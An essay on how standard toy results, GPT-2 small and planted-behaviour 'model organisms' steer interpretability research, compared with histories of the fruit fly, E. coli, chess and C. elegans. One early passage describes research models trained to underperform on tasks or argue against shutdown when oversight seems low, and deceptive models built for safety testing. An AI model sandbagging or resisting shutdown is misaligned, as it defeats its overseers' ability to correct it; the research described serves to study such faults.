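# How standard toy results and model organisms steer interpretability research

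## Background: circuits, standard subjects and what it means for an example to steer research

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right, rather than choosing the weights themselves, so even they usually cannot say how the finished system works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines "mechanistic" interpretability, the part of the field that matters most here, as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several hoped-for practical uses: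 monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a model's behaviour, and predicting how a model will act in new situations.

Much of this work returns to a few small networks and a few solved examples. Biologists similarly concentrated on the fruit fly, the mouse and a handful of other species, and the interpretability researchers Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should be their field's fruit fly. They also warn that choices made while studying such systems could push research in poor directions. Whether standard examples have steered the field, and whether for better or worse, is an open question with a good deal of scattered evidence.

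### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text, while feed-forward blocks compute their additions at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

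Raw activations are hard for people to interpret, so researchers look for larger units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Sometimes a single neuron is enough to identify a feature, but often it isn't. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference. Many researchers now try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

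A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector combines window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits formally by treating the network as a graph G = (V, E), where the nodes V are its components and the edges E are the weighted connections. A circuit is then a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that contains a coherent computation. Any selection of parts forms a subgraph, so the coherent computation is what distinguishes a circuit, and researchers need experiments to establish it.

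Researchers mainly use two experiments to test what a component does. In ablation, the researcher deletes the component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the component's value with the value it had on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "the capital of France is", but replaces the value at one attention head with the saved value from the Italy run. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that head carries information about which country is in the prompt.

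A simple score makes "moves towards" exact. Let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Then

effect of the patch = (D_France − D_patched) / (D_France − D_Italy).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Italy prompt and 1 after the patch. The effect is (4 − 1)/8 = 3/8, so patching this one head moves D three-eighths of the way from its France value to its Italy value.

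Because both prompts ask for a city, comparing them cannot reveal the parts of the network that determine that the answer should be a city. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find, and a researcher who copies the prompt design of a well-known paper also copies its limitations. The method can also take a lot of compute, because each test typically needs its own run of the model and a large model has many components. Faster approximations exist, but small networks remain much easier to work on, and any claim about the influence of famous examples has to account for this.

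### Three kinds of studied network

A standard subject is an existing network that many researchers choose to study. The best known is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters (roughly, its weights) and twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Other common choices are the smaller models in Google's Gemma family and the Pythia suite, which the research group EleutherAI released in a range of sizes with snapshots saved during training. All of these are real language models, and nobody knew in advance what a correct account of their internals would look like.

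Toy networks are small networks that researchers train on an invented task in the hope of understanding them fully. One much-studied example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The task has a complete mathematical description, so it is far easier to tell whether an explanation has left something out.

Researchers make a planted-behaviour model by training a language model to do something specific, usually something bad, so they know the behaviour in advance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical set of five versions of the open model Qwen3-8B, each with a single fault that appears only when the model's standing instructions suggest low oversight. One version completes 25 to 60 percent of a list of tasks and then stops. Another argues against shutting down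 or scaling back an AI system. Each faulty version has a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers, so a difference between the two probably comes from the fault rather than the extra training.

AI researchers now mainly use "model organism" to mean this planted kind. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from a team at the AI company Anthropic, was an early statement of this usage. It called for "in vitro" demonstrations of the failures that might make AI systems catastrophic. But Sharkey and colleagues apply the same phrase to GPT-2 and to the modular-addition network. The ambiguity matters because a researcher who detects a planted fault can check the result against a known answer, while a researcher who explains something in GPT-2 small can check it only against what earlier researchers concluded.

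### What biologists mean by a model organism

The term "model organism" is older in biology and has a stricter meaning there. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), describe model organisms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other species, especially humans. The US National Institutes of Health eventually recognised thirteen of them. In Ankeny and Leonelli's account, biologists credit these species with both a wide representational scope and a wide representational target, which sets them apart from other laboratory animals and plants. Representational scope is the range of other organisms to which the findings should extend. Biologists who study shell development in red-eared terrapins may expect to learn about turtles, while geneticists who study fruit flies often expect to learn about animals in general. Representational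 target is the phenomenon, or collection of phenomena, that the organism stands for. Dogs serve well for studying behaviour and disease, but their large genome and long generations make them awkward for genetics.

A species needs more than its biology to become a model organism. It needs a repertoire, meaning the tools, skills, institutions and shared assumptions that sustain research on it. These include stock centres that post standard strains to any laboratory, common databases, habits of sharing results before publication, and people who are good at raising money. Mouse stocks are scattered across many institutions, and mouse researchers have argued over whether the lack of a central source has held their work back. The famous species became famous because their advocates made them a necessary meeting point for different branches of biology. Ankeny and Leonelli deny that it was because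 they were objectively the best material.

Sharkey and colleagues would like interpretability research to have a standard network that is open and cheap to use, representative of many systems and phenomena, trained in a repeatable way on public data, and available in several copies, each trained from a different random starting point. The networks in use meet only some of these conditions, and researchers have not agreed on a single choice.

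A harder difficulty is scope, or which other systems a finding applies to. Biologists can appeal to common descent when they generalise across species, since a gene that regulates cell death in a worm may have a recognisable relative in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports doubts about whether neural networks can serve as model organisms, because they share no ancestry with anything and their scope is unclear. Those doubts concern networks as stand-ins for humans and animals, and are weaker when one network stands in for another. Two networks may share a design, a training method and much of their data, though this only makes similarity plausible. Interpretability's nearest counterpart to common descent is the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues, which holds that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. In 2020 they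 called their evidence for it anecdotal.

Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, separates exemplary models, which represent a larger group, from surrogate models, which substitute for one specific target that is out of reach. Biologists treat the zebrafish as an exemplary model of how vertebrate embryos develop, while a mouse in a drug trial is a surrogate for a human patient. An exemplary model has to be typical of its group, but a surrogate can be quite untypical as long as it responds to the treatment as the target would. Ankeny and Leonelli object that the major model organisms often serve as both, which is fair, but the distinction fits the networks rather well. People who study GPT-2 small mostly treat it as exemplary of transformer language models. Planted-behaviour models are surrogates for a deceptive AI system that does not yet exist or that nobody has caught. *Model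 Organisms of Misalignment* uses them this way when it argues that if a standard training method removed the deception from many purpose-built deceptive models, that would be some evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice. The strength of that inference depends on how closely planted deception resembles deception that arises without being planted.

Toy networks resemble the squid whose enormous nerve fibre let scientists measure nerve signals, and they don't fit comfortably under either heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such species Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh. Scientists choose them because one feature is unusually easy to study, though the species may not be typical.

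### Kuhn's exemplar

A finished piece of research, like a network, can become a standard. The classic account of how this happens comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in several senses. He later stressed one of them, the exemplar, which is a solved problem that other scientists learn from and copy. One of his examples is Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists get new puzzles from an exemplar, along with ways of solving them and a standard for judging proposed solutions. They apply it by seeing that a new problem resembles an old one. Students learn to do this through textbook exercises, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

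Bolker's exemplary model, which is a laboratory subject, is easy to confuse with Kuhn's exemplar, which is a result. GPT-2 small is a standard subject, and a published circuit inside it can become an exemplar. A researcher may repeat the circuit analysis on another network, or study GPT-2 small with no interest in that circuit, so heavy use of the network is weak evidence that the result is influential.

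In Kuhn's account, a field without exemplars spends much of its energy arguing about fundamentals, while shared commitments allow results to accumulate. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field has such commitments yet. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it resembled Kuhn's "pre-paradigmatic" stage, with no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate the results. The blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* replies that a paradigm already exists, that it has passed through two "waves", and that the second has run into a crisis. Whichever side is right, a solved example can shape the work of people who still disagree about theory. *Repertoires* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2016) offers an explicitly "post-Kuhnian" account in which skills, habits and material conditions do much to hold a research community together.

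### Four channels, and a missing comparison

An example steers research if researchers would have made different choices had it never appeared, or had another example become standard instead. Whether the steering helps is a separate question, which depends on whether the work it encourages yields true and useful findings about the networks people care about, and on what else the same effort could have achieved. An example could plausibly steer research by influencing which problems people choose, which tools they build, how they judge results and how newcomers are trained.

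If an example steers the choice of problems, later papers should study the same network, and tasks built on the same pattern, more often than cost and convenience would predict. Publication counts can show how often they do, but not whether researchers chose GPT-2 small because they admired an earlier result or because it runs on a laptop, so the reasons researchers give matter too.

Researchers can adopt an example's assumptions through their tools, even in work that never mentions the example. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that biologists who adopt a gene-mapping technique developed on a model organism also take on the assumption that the organism represents others. A similar case in interpretability would be software, or a procedure for finding circuits, built around the kinds of component that mattered in one famous case. Strong evidence of this influence would be a method that performs well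 on that case but poorly on a network with a different design or a task with a different structure.

An example can steer research through yardsticks, the measures researchers use to judge an explanation. A common one is faithfulness, which is how much of a network's behaviour on a task a proposed circuit reproduces by itself. A measure that suited one example can become the one every later paper reports. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, warns that young fields do not yet know which summary statistics to use, and that numbers can hide the complexity under study. To detect this influence, one would trace a measure back to the paper that made it popular, then check whether methods rank differently under another reasonable measure.

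Courses, tutorials and lists of suggested problems are easy to inspect and show what newcomers meet first, but their effect on later research is harder to establish. Researchers would have to compare people who learned on the standard examples with people who entered by another route, such as neuroscience, and see whether the first group keeps choosing similar problems when others are equally open to them. Even then, any difference might reflect tastes the two groups already had.

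All of this evidence is limited because there is only one interpretability field, it developed alongside its standard examples, and nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Biology has the same problem, even though its records are far better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an internal NIH study in which proposals using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall. Perhaps the label attracted the money, or strong laboratories preferred species that already had good research tools, or shared tools made the proposals better. Some critics have charged that model organisms are "swamping out" other research, and Ankeny and Leonelli answer that publication data do not tend to support the charge. This counts against the critics, but publication data cover only research that was done, so they miss any project that someone dropped because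 its organism had no stock centre.

Researchers can still vary one thing at a time by repeating an analysis on a second network, changing the metric, or comparing papers from before and after an example became famous. Repeating the analysis is the strongest of these tests because the researcher controls what changes, but it tests whether a finding holds in other networks and gives only indirect evidence of why people chose to look for it. Before-and-after comparisons give more direct evidence of that choice, but they are the least reliable because the models, computing budgets and number of people in the field were changing over the same years.

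## Historical case studies: the fruit fly and E. coli

Biologists have used standard organisms for more than a century, so historians can trace what happened to the questions each organism suited and to those it didn't. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the fullest record. *Lords of the Fly* (Kohler, 1994) follows the laboratory of the zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan from 1910 to 1940, first at Columbia University and then at Caltech. *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (Kohler, 1999) summarizes the book's argument.

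### Why the fly, and why 1910

Kohler argues that the fruit fly's advantages for genetics do not explain why Morgan chose it. He accepts the advantages themselves, which Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, roughly give as the reason for the choice: flies breed easily, live in half-pint milk bottles on bananas and produce a new generation every 10 to 14 days. But flies came into laboratories mostly as cheap material for student projects, since they were plentiful in autumn, stayed active through the winter and cost little to replace when a student killed a culture. Morgan was using them to study evolution, testing whether intense selection could push a species into a "mutating period" of unusual variation. After about two years the experiment had produced nothing. Cossins, in *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910*, adds that the group subjected roughly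 60 generations to extreme temperatures, acids, X-rays and radium, also without success.

Mutants began to appear in the first half of 1910. The most striking was a male with white eyes instead of red. White eyes appeared among its descendants in the proportions that Mendel's laws of heredity predict, and at first only in males, which tied the trait to the chromosome that determines sex. About a dozen other mutants followed within months. Morgan gave up the evolution experiment, and the laboratory soon worked almost entirely on flies and heredity.

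Kohler explains the timing by the size of the experiments. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so a student project with a few hundred flies will almost never show one. Morgan's largest crosses ran to more than a hundred thousand flies. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies too, but he missed fly genetics because he only wanted to know whether inbreeding made flies less fertile, and saved time by counting pupae instead of inspecting adults. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers, and it suggests that the fly's biology did not by itself determine the direction of research.

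### How the mutants made mapping the productive problem

Morgan's group at first sorted the fruit fly mutants by organ (eyes, bristles, body colour) and gave each one a formula listing which hereditary factors it had or lacked. Each time they found a new eye colour, they had to revise the formulas for the old ones.

Chromosome maps solved this. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to the offspring together, but when a female fly makes eggs, her paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments, and the swap can separate two genes that used to travel together. This is called crossing over. The further apart two genes lie, the more often it separates them. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant realised that the frequency could therefore serve as a measure of distance:

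distance between A and B = 100 × (offspring with a new combination of A and B) / (all offspring).

In an invented cross, 50 of 1,000 offspring show a new combination of genes A and B, so the distance between them is 5 units. If B and C are 8 units apart and A and C are 13 apart, B must lie between the other two. Over longer stretches, a second swap can undo the first, which makes the direct measurement too short, so mappers add up small intervals instead.

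A map like this needs many flies. The standard error of a distance is 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of new combinations and n the number of offspring. For the 5-unit distance, this is about 0.7 units with 1,000 flies and 0.15 units with 20,000. Precision mattered because many biologists still distrusted the idea of genes. So the group ran huge crosses, which turned up new mutants, and mapping each one required more crosses. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. Morgan was already complaining of a "deluge" in a letter to a colleague in early 1911, before the mapping project began.

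Kohler argues convincingly that the group settled on mapping because new mutants improved the system under mapping, whereas they had made it worse under the organ scheme. He also argues that practice came before theory, and that the ideas of genes, maps and crossing over arose because the fly's fertility forced people to handle data differently. That seems too strong. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard note that Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton had proposed that chromosomes carry Mendel's factors some years before Morgan's group had any mutants to map.

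### Building a fly that gave the same answer everywhere

Wild flies gave unreliable measurements because their chromosomes carried hidden lethal genes and other genes that modified the traits under study. Flies of the same species from different places therefore gave different results. Food, temperature and moisture also affected the outcome. If the map distance between two genes measured at Columbia came out differently in another laboratory, sceptics could dismiss mapping as something that worked only at Columbia.

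Sturtevant and his fellow students Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller first tried correction factors, which didn't work. Standardizing the food, bottles and procedures for crosses removed much of the variation, and the rest came from the flies themselves. Inbreeding removed part of that, because when close relatives mate for many generations, the line becomes nearly uniform and hidden harmful genes produce visible effects, so the breeder can discard the flies that carry them. Bridges then combined chromosome segments from many different lines into special mapping stocks, choosing combinations that gave clean Mendelian results. The work took about a decade. After that, two laboratories using the same stock and food could expect to measure the same map distances.

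Flies selected for agreement with a theory cannot provide much independent support for it. Geneticists gained an outside check in the 1930s, when they learned to use a microscope to read the bands on the giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of fly larvae. Flies that lacked a group of neighbouring genes on the map also lacked a visible piece of chromosome. The gene order on the map held up, but the spacing did not match exactly, because crossing over is more common in some regions than in others. Interpretability researchers get Bridges's kind of agreement without effort, because every copy of GPT-2 small has identical weights, but they have a harder time finding an outside check like the salivary gland chromosomes.

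### How free exchange spread the fly and its questions

Morgan's group sent mutant stocks free to any qualified researcher who asked, including stocks it had not yet written up. Kohler reconstructs the unwritten rules of this exchange from the letters sent with the flies. Recipients were expected to send stocks in return if asked, tell donors which experiments they planned, and request permission before using elaborate stocks such as Bridges's. Nobody could reserve a problem. When the geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that he and they had both started on, Sturtevant replied sharply that no one held a copyright on problems. The group credited only finished work, and Muller, who had many ideas but worked slowly, came to believe that Morgan had devised this rule to deprive him of the credit he was due.

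Morgan admitted that generosity was easier because there was plenty to share. Sharing also helped his laboratory. In 1911 and 1912, he could not keep up with the mutants, so he sent stocks to teachers at small colleges, who did part of the work in return for a doctorate. The later exchange network grew out of this arrangement. Students could join the field knowing that they would still have flies after they left, and every laboratory that repeated a cross made mapping look less like a peculiarity of one laboratory.

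Sending flies to other laboratories also steered those laboratories toward mapping. A mapping stock had marker genes chosen for that purpose and came with directions for use and news of other laboratories' findings. Recipients could study a different question, but the flies suited it less well and fewer colleagues could check the answer. Kohler credits the exchange with making mapping the standard form of genetics, when it had been one of several. The biologist Julian Huxley hoped that the crustacean *Gammarus* would become a "British drosophila", and Morgan's American opponents backed flatworms, but neither animal caught on.

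### What the mappers set aside, and how it came back

Mapping explains how genes pass from parents to offspring, but it explains little about how an egg turns into an animal or why wild populations vary. Many biologists at the time thought the drosophilists had given up too much by dropping these subjects for data on chromosomes. The choice was odd for Morgan, who according to Cossins had begun studying heredity as the key to development. The lab flies were also poorly suited to studying wild variation, because Bridges had spent years breeding variation out of them.

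Theodosius Dobzhansky, who joined Morgan's group from the Soviet Union in the late 1920s, brought wild variation back into fly research. He later turned to a wild relative, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. The giant chromosomes showed that wild flies often carry inversions, segments that run back to front, which can reveal ancestry. If one population has the order ABCDEFG, a second AEDCBFG and a third AEDGFBC, then one inversion separates the first from the second, and another that overlaps it separates the second from the third. The first and third differ by both inversions, so the second is probably the intermediate form. With enough populations, Dobzhansky could draw family trees within a species.

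Kohler calls material practices the "controlling factor" in the rapid growth of this project, and says that a quarrel inside the group freed Dobzhansky from its habits. The blog post *Review of "Lords of the Fly" by Robert E. Kohler* (2008) objects that, on Kohler's own evidence, the discovery that inversions reveal ancestry mattered just as much. The objection looks right, because without that discovery, trapping more flies would not have shown how they were related. In either case, the correction required a different species and fieldwork, though it relied on the mapping group's culture methods and chromosome skills.

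Development took much longer. The group's stocks included *bithorax*, a mutant with an extra pair of wing-like structures. It helped Sturtevant's student Edward Lewis discover the Hox genes, which control body layout across the animal kingdom. In the late 1970s, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus set out to find all the genes that lay down the pattern of the fly larva. They caused mutations with a chemical and inbred the descendants until some embryos had two copies of the same damaged gene. They examined the skins of the dead embryos, where rows of tiny hooks mark out the segments. The first results appeared in 1980. According to Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, the full set of screens produced 600 mutants in 120 genes, few enough genes to make the problem look manageable.

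This screen depended on tools that gene mappers had built. A mutation that kills embryos would normally disappear from a stock. Fly geneticists preserve it in flies that also carry a good copy of the gene on a "balancer", a chromosome whose many inversions keep the mutation from being lost through crossing over. No other laboratory animal had such a set of tools, so the mappers, who had set embryos aside, also made it possible to study them this way.

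Many of the genes belonged to signalling systems that also shape vertebrate embryos, a much better result than anyone could have expected. But the fly embryo is unusual in that its nuclei at first divide without forming separate cells, so regulatory proteins can spread between them and form gradients. The gene *bicoid*, which sets up the head end through such a gradient, turned out to be largely specific to flies, and vertebrates form their segments differently. Developmental biologists used the flour beetle *Tribolium* as a check, although it never had a mutant collection to match the fly's.

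The 1980 paper came nearly seventy years after the first maps, and some of that delay had causes other than the fly. Fly eggs are opaque, methods for isolating genes arrived only in the 1970s, and embryologists had meanwhile carried on with newts, frogs and sea urchins. The standard fly probably kept geneticists and embryologists apart for longer than necessary, but nobody can say by how many years.

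### E. coli and the strain that happened to mate

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* entered genetics partly through former fruit fly researchers. The fly geneticist George Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum had switched to bread mould, where they linked genes to enzymes by collecting mutants that could not make particular nutrients. Tatum then tried the same approach on *E. coli*. Like the fly, the strain he used was already at hand. Called K-12, it came from a patient in 1922, and Stanford University had kept it for teaching.

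In 1946 Joshua Lederberg, a medical student on leave to work with Tatum, used K-12 to test whether bacteria exchange genes. One strain could not make the nutrients biotin and methionine, and the other could not make threonine and leucine, so neither could grow on a medium that lacked all four. When Lederberg and Tatum mixed the two, about one cell in ten million grew. If each defect is reversed by a chance mutation in one cell in ten million, both should be reversed together in only one in a hundred trillion (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴). A culture of a billion cells should then have practically no such cells, but it had about a hundred, so the strains had to be combining their genes.

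Luck played a large part in the result. K-12 can mate because it carries a small extra piece of DNA that most strains lack. Lederberg later estimated that about one strain in twenty would have worked. Strain B, which researchers on bacterial viruses favoured, lacks this DNA and would have given a negative result, from which people might well have concluded that bacteria in general do not mate.

Bacterial geneticists then took up the drosophilists' problem of mapping genes. François Jacob and Élie Wollman, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, let bacteria mate and separated the pairs in a kitchen blender after a set number of minutes. The donor's chromosome enters the recipient one end first, so a gene's arrival time gives its position. A full transfer takes about 100 minutes, and for decades geneticists gave positions on the *E. coli* map in minutes.

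Mating also let researchers study how cells turn genes on and off. *E. coli* makes the enzyme that digests lactose only when lactose is present, but some mutants make it all the time. Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Jacques Monod transferred working copies of the enzyme gene and a regulatory gene into cells that lacked both, with no lactose present. The cells began to make the enzyme almost at once, then stopped after an hour or two. This makes sense if the regulatory gene produces a repressor, a substance that shuts the enzyme gene off and takes time to build up. Other mutations also caused constant production, but only from genes on the same piece of DNA, which suggested that the repressor attaches to a site on that DNA. In the full account, published in 1961, the repressor binds to this site and blocks the neighbouring genes until lactose disables it.

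### Was it true of the elephant?

Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. Jacob and Monod published a version in 1961 and called it a well-known axiom, partly as a joke. Even so, it is a claim about representational scope, and biologists have since been able to test it.

What biologists learned about the genetic code in *E. coli* held almost completely in mammals. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the code's first three-letter word in 1961 using extracts of *E. coli*, and each word specifies the same amino acid in mammals, apart from a few exceptions such as the code in mitochondria. In 1978 *E. coli* made human insulin from a synthetic gene, which would not have worked if the codes had differed much. The basic scheme of DNA replication is also shared. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed in *E. coli* in 1958 that each new double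 helix keeps one old strand and gains one new one, and the same happens in elephants. The replication machinery differs more. *E. coli* starts copying its circular chromosome at one point, while an elephant cell starts at thousands.

The structure of genes in *E. coli* did not generalize to mammals. In *E. coli* a gene is normally one unbroken stretch of DNA, and biologists assumed that all genes were like this. In 1977 groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts compared messenger RNA from a virus that infects human cells with the DNA it was copied from. Under the electron microscope, loops of DNA stuck out wherever the RNA had no matching sequence, because the cell had cut pieces out of the RNA and joined up the rest. Most mammalian genes turned out to be interrupted in this way, which further work on ordinary *E. coli* genes would not have revealed.

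Findings about gene regulation generalize only in part. The principle that some genes make proteins which attach to DNA and control other genes holds everywhere, and many of the fly's patterning genes work this way. The specific arrangement of a repressor binding next to the genes it blocks does not carry over well. In cells with nuclei, DNA is wound around proteins that tend to keep genes off, so much of the control comes from activators, which often bind thousands of DNA letters away from the genes they turn on.

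Jacob and Monod's example also misled people about *E. coli* itself. In 1965 Ellis Englesberg and colleagues reported that the bacterium's genes for digesting the sugar arabinose need an activator. Other bacterial geneticists spent years looking for a hidden repressor that would explain the result. Later work showed that even the lactose genes need an activator to run at full strength. The mistake came from the exemplar rather than the organism. *E. coli* has both kinds of control, so researchers could have corrected the mistake without switching to another species.

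Biologists worked out most of life's basic molecular machinery in about twenty years by running cheap, fast experiments on a shared strain. This work also led to an oversimplified picture of genes and their control, which researchers began to revise once they could study animal viruses and isolate genes from any species. They isolated these genes largely with enzymes and carrier DNA taken from bacteria, including *E. coli*. Some researchers had already begun looking for a simple animal to study, among them Sydney Brenner, who chose the worm *C. elegans*. Davis (2004), in *The age of model organisms*, credits the century of intense work on a few species with making today's comparisons between genomes possible, and argues that the accompanying emphasis on universality and simplicity is now fading.

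### Chess, the Drosophila of AI

AI researchers had a model organism, chess, long before interpretability research existed. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the computer time he was spending on chess at a Moscow physics institute, and he called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) uses Kohler's history to examine what followed from taking the comparison seriously.

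A typical master game lasts about 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, so a complete tree of possibilities has more than 10¹³⁰ branches. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a program to choose a move without searching the whole tree. A "Type A" program examines every continuation to a fixed depth, while a "Type B" program follows only a few promising moves, more as a person would. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out Type A in detail, using a procedure called minimax. The program scores each position at that depth, with high numbers good for White, and works backwards on the assumption that White will choose the highest score available and Black the lowest. If Black's replies to move A are worth +1 and 0, and the replies to move B are worth −2 and +3, then A is worth 0, B is worth −2, and White plays A. With a refinement called alpha–beta pruning, the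 program can skip the other reply to B once it has found the −2, because B is already worse than A.

Minimax was easy to write and hard to break. One 1976 version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It played better on each faster computer without any new ideas, and chess's existing rating system measured the improvement. Ensmenger argues that this mattered a lot to a field with few visible successes, especially after a hostile British report led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s. A minimax program won the first American computer championships early in that decade, and Type B work nearly stopped. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and IBM then dismantled the machine.

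John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended chess as a research subject. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), an imaginary critic tells the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to work on elephants because they are more useful, and Morgan replies that flies breed in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. But McCarthy also complained in that talk that computer chess belonged to sportsmen and businessmen, who published too little about how their programs worked. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), written after Deep Blue's victory, he compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their efforts since 1910 on "breeding racing Drosophila".

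McCarthy's 1997 review describes methods that computer chess abandoned or never developed. Early programs discarded unpromising moves before searching them, until programmers found around 1969 that checking every move worked better. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but that idea disappeared too. People also split a position into parts and think about each separately, which chess programs never did. McCarthy argued that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

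Ensmenger agrees with McCarthy that tournaments rewarded computing power over insight, and that much of the damage came from the way researchers played chess rather than from the game. McCarthy thought chess could become a proper fruit fly again if tournaments strictly limited computation, and pointed to good scientific work on chess outside the tournaments. Ensmenger is more pessimistic, because the ratings, competitions and large amateur following that made chess attractive also kept researchers using minimax. McCarthy's joke also depends on genetics never having gone off course, whereas Ensmenger, following Kohler, thinks fruit fly genetics had settled into routine mapping too, until wild flies rescued it. He wrote that computer chess had no similar recovery.

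Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe a single system that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, and beat a leading program at each. It searches selectively, guided by a neural network. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, reports that it beat the top conventional chess program with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses while examining far fewer positions per second. This partly vindicates McCarthy, who had wanted programs that choose what to look at. But training the system took a lot of computation, since it played more games against itself in a few hours than people have ever recorded. Researchers moved away from minimax largely because of Go, which has too many possible moves for minimax to work well. Chess has also become a subject for interpretability research. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that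 human players use.

Chess gave AI researchers an exact measure of progress and some lasting search techniques. Winning then replaced understanding as the goal, and the correction came mostly from work on a different game. Fruit fly research had no championship to win, which may be one reason its detour did less harm.

### What a few celebrated histories can show

These histories are good evidence that a standard can steer research, because letters, stocks and programs show people changing their plans in response to one. The histories also show how this happens. But they are poor evidence of how often the steering benefits research, because historians write about the fly and *E. coli* for their success and about chess for its fame. Kohler mentions that biologists also tried grasshoppers, fungus gnats, flatworms and *Gammarus* and gave them up, but hardly anyone has written a book about those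 organisms.

This selection could have a large effect. If biologists adopted a hundred organisms, half of them turned out well, and historians wrote up every success but only one failure in twenty-five, the published histories would cover 50 successes and 2 failures. A reader would put the success rate at 96 percent when it was 50.

A similar bias affects the cases that ended well. We know that standard organisms obscured wild variation, embryos and interrupted genes for a while because somebody eventually found them by another route. If a standard organism still obscures something that nobody has found, its history will read as a plain success.

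## Historical case study: C. elegans and its complete wiring diagram

Sydney Brenner chose the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* after looking for an animal to suit a problem he had already written down, whereas the fruit fly and *E. coli* entered genetics largely because they were already at hand. The results can therefore be compared with his plan, which was to list every part of a nervous system and every connection, then work out how the whole system produces behaviour. Interpretability researchers attempt something similar with small networks.

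### An animal picked to be described completely

By 1963 Brenner thought that molecular biologists would soon solve their classical problems. In a letter that June to Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory in Cambridge, he complained of biologists' "inability to define unitary steps" in development and the nervous system. He proposed to find those steps by genetic analysis of a small animal, as *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration* recounts.

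Brenner needed an animal with convenient genetics, some behaviour worth explaining, and a nervous system small enough to map synapse by synapse (synapses are the contacts through which neurons signal to each other). *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes his search. The fruit fly met the first two conditions but has some 100,000 neurons. Only an electron microscope can resolve synapses, and its field of view is tiny, so the animal could be no more than about a millimetre long. Brenner collected candidates, some of them from pond water, and his technician Nichol Thomson sliced and photographed them. Thomson's first attempt with *C. elegans* failed because the specimen was a dormant larva with an impenetrable skin. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult gave clear pictures. The species has about 300 neurons, which are the same in every individual, as well as a transparent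 body and a life cycle of three and a half days.

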